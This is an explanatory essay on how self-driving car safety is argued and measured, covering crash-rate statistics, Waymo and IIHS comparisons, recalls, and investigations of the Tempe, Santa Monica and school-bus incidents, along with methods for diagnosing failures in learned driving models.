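Nobody can write a comparable specification for what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. A detector that finds the pedestrian in each of 1,000 test images may still miss the one in the next image, and engineers can't tell whether it will by reading its weights. They can only estimate how often it misses pedestrians, with a margin of error.

A rule-based car also needs some statistical testing, because code review can confirm that the program assumes braking of 6 m/s² but cannot show how often the road is too slippery to brake that hard.

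### Two standards and the safety case

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate standards for faults and for inadequate performance. ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken wire, a memory error or a programming bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily people could avoid the harm. The rating determines how strictly they must design and test the parts involved.

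ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a pedestrian behind a van. Most mistakes by trained networks are of this kind. The standard requires engineers to search for situations that trigger such hazards, including ones they haven't thought of yet, and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Malfunctions, such as a failed brake computer, fall under ISO 26262.

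A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo's safety case starts from the goal that the car should pose no unreasonable risk. The company then divides up the possible hazards, sets a criterion for each and assesses the evidence. Evidence for the hazard of pedestrians stepping out from behind vehicles might include the detector's miss rate, braking tests and simulated encounters. The argument can fail if the list of hazards is incomplete.

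### How many miles without a crash

Suppose crashes happen independently of each other at a constant rate *r* per mile. The probability of driving *N* miles without one is e^(−*rN*). This falls to 5% when *rN* = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so after *N* miles without a crash, engineers can be 95% confident that

*r* ≤ 3 / *N*

The same rule applies to the detector that found all 1,000 pedestrians. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

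US traffic crashes killed 1.10 people per 100 million miles driven in 2025, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) report *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.000000011 ≈ 273 million miles without a death. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 294 million miles, but the rate is usually lower in the first half of the year than in the second.

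A fleet whose true death rate was half the national rate would still have only a 22% chance of passing this test by driving 273 million miles without a death. After one death, the upper limit rises to about 4.7 / *N*, so the fleet needs 431 million miles in total.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. The first two rates in this table are Waymo's estimates for human drivers on the kinds of street its cars use, and they count vehicles in crashes. The third counts deaths on all US roads.

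| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.011 | 273 million |

A driverless fleet can have some crashes and still show an improvement over human drivers. In 5 million miles, human drivers would be in about 19 injury crashes. If a driverless fleet had only three over the same distance, the probability of three or fewer at the human rate would be about one in 100,000.

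### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The intervals below are calculated from the crash counts using the Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates. They don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

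| Crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| – between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| – front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| – with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| – with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| – with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

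The improvement is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, probably because another driver often causes them. A car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough miles to judge deaths separately.

### Matching the human benchmark

A fair comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers has to count the same kinds of crashes for both. Companies have had to report even slight contact to NHTSA, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers often don't report crashes. Waymo therefore focuses on injuries and airbag deployments, and adjusts the human injury crash rate on the assumption that police records miss 32% of these crashes. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction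 would be 74% instead of 82%. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments include no such adjustment.

A comparison of self-driving cars with human drivers should also count crashes the same way for both. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles. Waymo counts each of its cars that crashes, so it compares that count with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes. US crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so using the number of human crashes per mile instead would make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high relative to the human rate.

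The benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the same counties and leaves out freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For example, suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the city centre and 2 in the suburbs. If people drive 20% of their miles in the centre, their average is 2.8. If Waymo drives 70% of its miles there, the weighted benchmark is 4.8.

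This adjustment can't account for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. That may bias the comparison against Waymo, since crash rates are higher late at night.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They kept 159 crashes, 89 of which involved Waymo cars. The comparison used only the 64 Waymo crashes in which the car had no human driver.

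Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

Rates for smaller groups of crashes are very uncertain. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly above the human rate, but it was based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag's figure for the distance. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, based on three crashes, and the true rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower to 269% higher. None of the crashes was fatal. At the human rate in the same places, Waymo would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes, so it had about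 a one-in-three chance of having none even if it was no safer than human drivers.

For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. But their benchmark for human drivers was 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's was 3.77. In San Francisco the two benchmarks were even further apart, at 1.27 and 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the districts it serves. The reduction in San Francisco is 76% by their figures and 90% by Waymo's, so the estimate for a single city depends heavily on the benchmark, though the reduction is large either way.

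The IIHS study isn't fully independent, because it had to use the mileage that Waymo publishes.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept this average as a useful baseline but warn that a car can beat it and still not be "safe". Waymo replies that its comparison measures its cars' effect on today's traffic. The company uses a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver in other tests, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because it has no data on their mileage.

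The human average also includes old cars without modern safety features. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains little of the gap, although Waymo took part in the study.

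Driverless cars also travel empty between passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found the car empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Of those, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people on board. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed fell by 82% as well. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to account for most of the improvement.

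Other limits are harder to address with the existing data. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's record may not hold elsewhere, because it drives only on urban roads that it has mapped in advance. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Crash counts do leave out some harm, such as when a car blocks a fire engine without touching anything.

### What a software update does to earlier evidence

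The formula 3 / *N* assumes that the crash rate stays constant for all *N* miles. A software release can change the rate, so miles driven before the release are evidence about somewhat different software. Suppose a company updates its software every 10 million miles and counts only the miles since the last update. Even with no serious injuries, the upper limit would be at least 0.3 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.21.

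How useful the miles driven before an update are for judging the updated software depends partly on the kind of software. After changing hand-written code, engineers can list the altered lines and argue that the rest works as before. Retraining a neural network can change all its weights, so engineers also have to retest what it could already do.

Waymo combines the miles from all its releases. It argues that splitting them up would make the results less certain, that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that researchers also pool different manufacturers' systems when they study automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the average effect so far, but it can hide a bad release. Suppose a new version had twice the usual rate of injury crashes over its first 10 million miles. Waymo's overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million. Counting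 that version separately would show about 13 injury crashes instead of the expected 7, which would be a fairly clear warning, though it would come only after people had been injured.

Changes between periods are also hard to interpret. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. The drop might reflect better software, but the 2023 rate is based on only 16 crashes, so it might also be chance.

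Waymo says it tests each candidate release against set criteria before using it, and later uses the crash record to check that process. Miles driven by earlier versions are therefore evidence that the approval process has worked so far, but weaker evidence that the newest version is safe.

### Supervised miles and Tesla's driverless service

Miles driven with a human supervisor don't show how often a car would crash without one. Suppose the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash once in 10,000 miles, and the supervisor catches 99% of these mistakes. The car would then crash once in a million miles with the supervisor and once in 10,000 miles without. Tesla's customers supervise its driving system, so their miles can't simply be added to those of its robotaxis.

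Little is known about the safety of the robotaxis themselves. Tesla, which already ran robotaxis in Texas, began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs on September 3, 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards. The inquiry is not a finding that the car drives badly.

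Companies must report crashes but not the miles their cars drive. In July 2026, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) noted that Waymo was the only company to publish its driverless mileage, so nobody outside Tesla can calculate a comparable crash rate for Tesla's service. Researchers can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for driverless cars and human drivers, but such comparisons can mislead. In the IIHS data, 30% of Waymo's driverless crashes were front to rear, compared with 17% for Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in 2023. Waymo may have had more front-to-rear crashes per mile, or just fewer crashes of other types.

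Even with published mileage, a small fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take about five months to cover the 14 million miles needed to judge serious injuries, provided none occurred. It would take seven and a half years to cover the 273 million miles needed to judge deaths.

### Why crash rates can't settle the argument over architecture

Waymo's record shows that its service as a whole has fewer crashes than human drivers, but not which part of the service is responsible for this. Besides its learned model, Waymo uses lidar and radar, detailed maps, a safety checker and remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the car on request. Waymo says remote assistance is part of the reason it could expand safely.

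Suppose one company has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles and another has 1.4. The routes explain the whole difference if the first company's are half as dangerous. Even if the routes are equally dangerous, the difference could come from the extra sensors, the maps, the remote staff or the planner. To isolate the planner's effect, a company would have to randomly assign two versions of it to the same cars on the same streets and change nothing else. Look ran a similar test in simulation by replacing only UniAD's final planning step.

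A comparison with human drivers can't decide between rules and learning either, since people use neither kind of software.

### One fault in every car

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but cars with the same software can all make the same mistake in the same situation, even if their average crash rate is low.

Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems in May 2026 because a car might slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road, which could make it lose control, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). In June, it recalled 3,871 systems because a car might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). An earlier recall concerned stopped school buses. The May and June figures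 count the systems that had the faulty software, not the cars that failed, and the two notices don't include how often the cars made these mistakes.

Shared faults also make 3 / *N* less reliable, because it assumes that failures are independent. Suppose a flood comes once in 100 days on average and makes 20 cars fail each time. A 50-day test would then have an average of ten failures. The chance of having none would be 1 in 22,000 if the failures were independent, but it is 61% because they come in groups of 20.

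The construction-zone fault couldn't have affected Waymo's published comparison, which covers only surface streets. Engineers therefore have to look for such faults directly, for example by testing the car in closed lanes and on flooded roads, in line with ISO 21448.

Shared software lets a company correct its whole fleet quickly. Waymo first responded to the flooding fault by tightening its weather limits and updating its maps, and every affected car had the change by April 20, before the formal recall. After the construction-zone fault, it restricted freeway driving. Both measures limited where the cars could go while engineers worked on the driving software.

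## Finding out why a car failed

To repair a car's software, rather than just keep the car off freeways or flooded roads, engineers need to know what each part of the software produced, why it did so, and what change would have prevented the failure. They can often answer one of these questions but not the others.

Suppose the ego car keeps its speed beside the parked van and hits the pedestrian. The log records that the tracker gave a 0.89 probability that she was a pedestrian, and that the forecaster gave her a 0.1% chance of stepping out. The planner kept its speed because it slows down only if the risk is above 0.22%. The 0.1% forecast is harder to explain than the planner's decision because it came from trained weights. Even so, engineers can tell that the car would have slowed down if the forecast had been 5%, or if the collision penalty had been 10,000 instead of 1,000, which would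 have lowered the planner's threshold to 0.022%.

### Logs, replays and swaps

The investigation starts with the log, which ideally contains the raw sensor data, the time-stamped output of each part, the commands to the brakes and steering, and the software version. If the car saved only its list of objects, engineers can tell that a pedestrian was missing from the list, but not whether she was visible in the camera image.

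Next, engineers replay the drive by running the same software on the logged sensor data. They first check that the replay produces the same outputs as the car did, because random sampling and timing can change them. Suppose a planner samples 64 possible futures and 2.25% of all futures end in a collision. In about 23% of runs, none of the 64 samples will contain a collision, so the planner may brake in one replay and not in the next unless the log also stores the random numbers. A lidar frame that reached the car's planner too late may also arrive on time in the replay.

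Engineers can then swap one part and leave the rest unchanged, as Look did by replacing only UniAD's planner. In the example, they would change the forecast from 0.1% to 5% and see whether the planner slows down. But a single swap can mislead them. Suppose the detector found the pedestrian a second late, the planner also braked too gently, and correcting either fault would have prevented the crash. A team that tests only one of these parts will blame it and miss the fault in the other. Testing every combination of corrections takes four runs for two suspected faults and 1,024 for ten.

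A replay of a recorded drive is valid only until the changed software would have moved the car differently. If the software brakes half a second earlier, the images recorded after that show the street from places where the car would no longer be. From that point, engineers need a simulator and have to assume how other road users would have behaved.

### The Santa Monica collision

On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the preliminary facts. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers. The girl got out of a car in a queue and quickly crossed the road in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo car, driving at 17 mph (7.6 m/s),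 braked but hit her with its front right corner. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) compares the company's car with a human driver. The car slowed to less than 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of the speed, so that impact would have had more than five times the energy. The post doesn't name the model or give its assumptions.

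A rough calculation shows how much depends on them. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 m, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 m. The two impacts therefore differ by 2 m of braking, which a car at 17 mph covers in about a quarter of a second. If the human were modeled as reacting slightly faster, the advantage would be much smaller.

The comparison also seems to assume that the human would have arrived at 17 mph. With the same braking and the same slower reaction, a driver going 12 mph would have stopped just before reaching the girl. A cautious driver might have chosen that speed on a street full of children and stopped cars. NHTSA announced in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) that it would examine whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, and whether it kept to the speed limits. The collision happened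 in a 25 mph zone, but only about 12 m past the end of a 15 mph zone, which the car had left about two seconds earlier.

NHTSA says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB says the SUV was in a queue at a stop sign. Simulating the crash requires the SUV's exact position, because that determines when the sensors could first have detected the girl. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

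In an earlier study, Waymo used this kind of simulation on a larger scale. It reconstructed 72 fatal crashes between human drivers and other road users and replaced the human drivers with its own software, one at a time. When the software replaced the driver who had made the first unexpected move, it avoided every crash. Replacing the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake is a harder test, since a car that doesn't make the first mistake usually has no crash to avoid.

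### The Tempe crash, second by second

For the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, investigators had much better evidence. On the evening of March 18, a test car from Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself while an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to supervise. Uber gave investigators the car's data and a playback of what the sensors had recorded, from which they built the timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

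| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
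| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors worked. The software detected the woman when she was about 107 m away and kept detecting her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and never predicted that she would cross.

### Why the software didn't predict her path

The classifier was repeatedly wrong. Engineers normally train such classifiers on labelled examples, so this was probably a failure of the learned part. But the misclassifications caused harm mostly through the rules that engineers had written around the classifier.

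Under one rule, whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored all the object's earlier positions when it predicted a path. If a person walks across the road at 1.4 m/s, two positions measured half a second apart differ by 0.7 m, which gives her speed and direction. If her class changes between the two measurements, the software has only one position left and can't calculate either. In Tempe, this happened several times in three seconds.

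Other rules substituted assumptions for the missing information. The software treated an object classified as "other" as stationary, and it normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. It assumed no goal for a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from the pedestrian's speed if the classification stayed the same. The software therefore treated the woman as either stationary or travelling along the next lane, and in neither case did it predict that she would enter the car's path.

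The car did not need any of these labels to be right in order to brake. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a comment on a mailing list for safety engineers, PBL points out that the design did not allow for a rule that any object on a collision course is dangerous, whatever it is. A Kalman filter that kept the same track each time the label changed could have estimated the object's speed, which such a rule needs.

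The car could have stopped if its software had predicted the crossing 3.9 seconds before impact, or even 2.5 seconds before, though with little room to spare. Uber's software braked at no more than 7 m/s² and increased its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, stopping from 20 m/s takes about 42 m. The car was 74 m away at 3.9 seconds and about 46 m away at 2.5 seconds.

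### The one-second delay

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake hard. During the delay, the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but the car didn't warn her that the delay had begun.

After that one second, another rule applied. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent a collision, the software sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually, rather than brake as hard as it could to reduce the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

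The delay probably mattered less than the discarded history, because by 1.2 seconds before impact the software could no longer avoid the collision. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking at once, within Uber's limits, would have lowered the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph, because the braking force had to build up so slowly. Uber later let the force build up four times as fast. With that change and immediate braking, the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph.

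### What would have prevented the crash

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for most of the last six seconds. The agency listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. These findings are consistent with the analysis of the software, since either an attentive operator or better rules in the software would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

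Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber's installation switched this off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at constant speed, so it probably overstates somewhat how well the system would have done.

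Uber also ran a simulation with software from September 2018. The new version kept an object's history when its class changed, could predict crossings outside crosswalks, and no longer delayed emergency braking. It began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. But it also recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 m away, which the old version never did. The simulation therefore shows that the changes together would have prevented the crash, but not which of them were necessary. To test the effect of the history rule alone, engineers would have to feed the original sequence of wrong labels into the software and change only that rule.

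### How a better forecast led cars past school buses

The rules involved in the Tempe crash had been faulty from the start. In Waymo's school bus incidents, an existing feature caused harm only after engineers changed another part of the software.

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and past children getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA opened an inquiry in October.

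Waymo explained the defect in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features to keep the car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include city buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

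Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the car moves out of the way if there is more than a 50% chance that a bus driver wants to drive on. For a stopped school bus, the old forecaster puts that chance at 30% and the new one puts it at 60%. The new figure may be more accurate, since the bus will soon leave. A test of forecasting errors could show an improvement, and a test of the feature with the old forecasts would find nothing wrong. Engineers would find the fault only by testing the new forecaster and the feature together beside a stopped school bus.

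Waymo noticed in October that its cars were passing school buses more often, and it installed a fix across the affected fleet between November 5 and 17. The fix made the cars prioritise waiting for a bus with flashing lights over clearing the way. A prediction that the bus is about to move should therefore no longer cause the car to pass it. The company knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It filed a recall for 3,067 driving systems in December.

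This account is Waymo's diagnosis of its own software. It describes what the software predicted and what change should prevent the same error. It doesn't explain why the new method produced those predictions or specify whether the priority feature was hand-written or learned.

Phil Koopman, the safety researcher who called end-to-end driving dangerous, argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the behaviour was new that autumn, the many safe miles before it were driven with different software and didn't predict how the cars would behave around school buses. Waymo's filing confirms that this defect was new.

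### Incidents after the fix

The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The update didn't reach every car until November 17, so violations before then could have involved the old software, but later ones could not. Education Week (2026) reported that by January 2026 the district had documented 23 violations and said they had continued after the recall.

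NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on January 12 in which an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

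In this case the car had stopped correctly, without needing to conclude that it was blocking anyone, and went on after a person gave it a wrong answer. That answer may not fully explain the failure. Investigators still have to determine why the car needed to ask, why the agent answered as they did, and whether the software should have accepted a "No" that contradicted what was visible to its own cameras. The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause.

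In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said its fix was complete. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

The finding shows that the cars kept passing school buses after the fix, but not that the fix had no effect. Suppose the cars passed ten buses a month in the two months before the fix and five a month in the eight school months after it. The fix would have halved the rate, but two-thirds of the 60 incidents would still have come after it. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the real rates.

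Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is not good evidence of improvement, because violations are not always recorded. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record passing cars, while reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching.

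Later in November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice on the same day, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One recall was for cars that didn't stay stopped when police officers signalled them to, and the other was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes. The first failure looks much like driving on after stopping for a bus. Engineers can test whether the two have the same cause, but January's wrong "No" shows that the same behaviour can have more than one cause.

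### Readable outputs and saliency maps

In both cases, investigators learned most from outputs that people can read, such as "bicycle, stationary" or "blocking a priority vehicle". Many learned models also produce readable outputs, but such an output explains what the car did only if the car's action depended on it.

If a car's planner receives only a list of objects, that list is all the information it has about other road users. But UniAD's planner sometimes produced a reasonable path even though the tracker had missed an object, so it must have used information that wasn't in the list. Waymo's current model combines a list of objects with learned features, so it could also use information that isn't in its list.

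Engineers can test whether an intermediate output affected the car's driving by editing that output and running the rest of the model again. If they delete the pedestrian from the list of detected objects and the car no longer brakes, the braking depended on that entry. If the car still brakes, it reacted to something else, perhaps to features that also carry information about the pedestrian.

A saliency map tries to explain the decision of a network that has no readable outputs by colouring the parts of the camera image that influenced it. One common method uses backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, to calculate how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

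Such a map can miss the real cause. Suppose a network brakes at 6 m/s² whenever its evidence for a pedestrian is above 1, and the pedestrian's pixels bring the evidence to 3. Darkening those pixels slightly lowers the evidence to 2.9, and the car brakes as before. The map therefore leaves the pedestrian uncoloured, even though without her in the image the evidence would be 0 and the car wouldn't brake.

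A map that colours the outlines of people and cars can also mislead. An engineer may conclude that the network is responding to the people and cars, when the method may only be picking out sharp edges. One check is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

Another check is to cover the coloured area. Suppose this lowers the braking from 6 to 1 m/s², while covering a random area of the same size lowers it only to 5.8. The coloured area then had a real effect. But a grey patch in the road is itself unusual, and the network may react to the patch. A better test is to remove the pedestrian and fill in the street behind her, or to use a simulator that can render the scene without her. Such tests can help show whether the network is responding to the pedestrian or to something else the map might colour, such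 as De Haan and colleagues' dashboard light.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Planners built on language models can state a reason in words, such as "the car ahead is slowing, so I am braking". Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* that nothing guarantees that the stated reason determines how the car drives. Many of these models learn from explanations that people or other models wrote after the fact. A model can learn to produce a plausible explanation and a good trajectory from the same images without using either to produce the other.

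To fix this, the team took the explanations from rule-based planners. It ran three of them in simulation, including the Intelligent Driver Model and PDM-Closed, and recorded the steps each one took to choose its trajectory. It turned these records into short texts describing the scene, the active constraint, the options and the decision. Then it trained a language model with about 4 billion parameters to write such a text and then the trajectory.

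For a rule-based planner such as the Intelligent Driver Model, the record is enough to explain why the car braked as it did, because anyone can change the closing speed in the formula and recalculate the braking.

Training on these texts made the language model imitate the rule-based planner more closely. The model's error is the average distance between its planned positions over three seconds and the trajectory that the planner chose. With three cameras, this error fell from 0.47 to 0.28 with concise texts and to 0.26 with detailed ones. With eight cameras, the detailed texts lowered it from 0.54 to 0.26.

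Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning is tied to the motion "by construction" holds for the training examples, but not necessarily for the trained network. Training the network to write about the gap and the closing speed may have led it to extract better features from the images. That would improve the trajectory even if the network didn't use its own text to plan it, so accuracy can't show whether the network uses the text.

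Engineers can test whether the model's written reasoning affects its driving by editing the text. They could let the model write "closing at 5 m/s" about the car ahead, change this to "closing at 0 m/s", and have the model continue to the trajectory. The text has a strong influence if the planned braking disappears in 90 of 100 scenes, but little influence if it disappears in only five. They should also try the reverse, by removing the car ahead from the images and leaving the text as it was. If the model no longer plans to brake, it is following the images rather than the text.

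Until a model passes such tests, investigators should treat its stated reason as a hypothesis. The reason may help them find the part of the scene that affected the car's behavior, but they still have to change that part in a replay and see whether the car acts differently.

### Rules that fail in combination

Rule-based software is easier to investigate, but its failures aren't necessarily easier to foresee. Each of Uber's rules had a purpose an engineer could defend. A new class may call for a new assumption about where an object is going, an unknown object often stands still, and a short delay prevents some false alarms. Together, the rules let the car drive towards a person for more than four seconds without predicting that it would hit her.

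A program with 30 such rules has 435 pairs of rules and 4,060 groups of three, and each combination can behave differently from one traffic scene to the next. Reviewers can check every rule against its specification and still miss a dangerous combination. But hand-written rules make a failure easier to trace and fix after a crash. Once investigators had the Tempe log, they could trace the missing prediction to a particular rule, and Uber could change that rule without retraining anything.

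That advantage depends on someone noticing the problem in time. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and their operators routinely encountered people crossing the road outside crosswalks.
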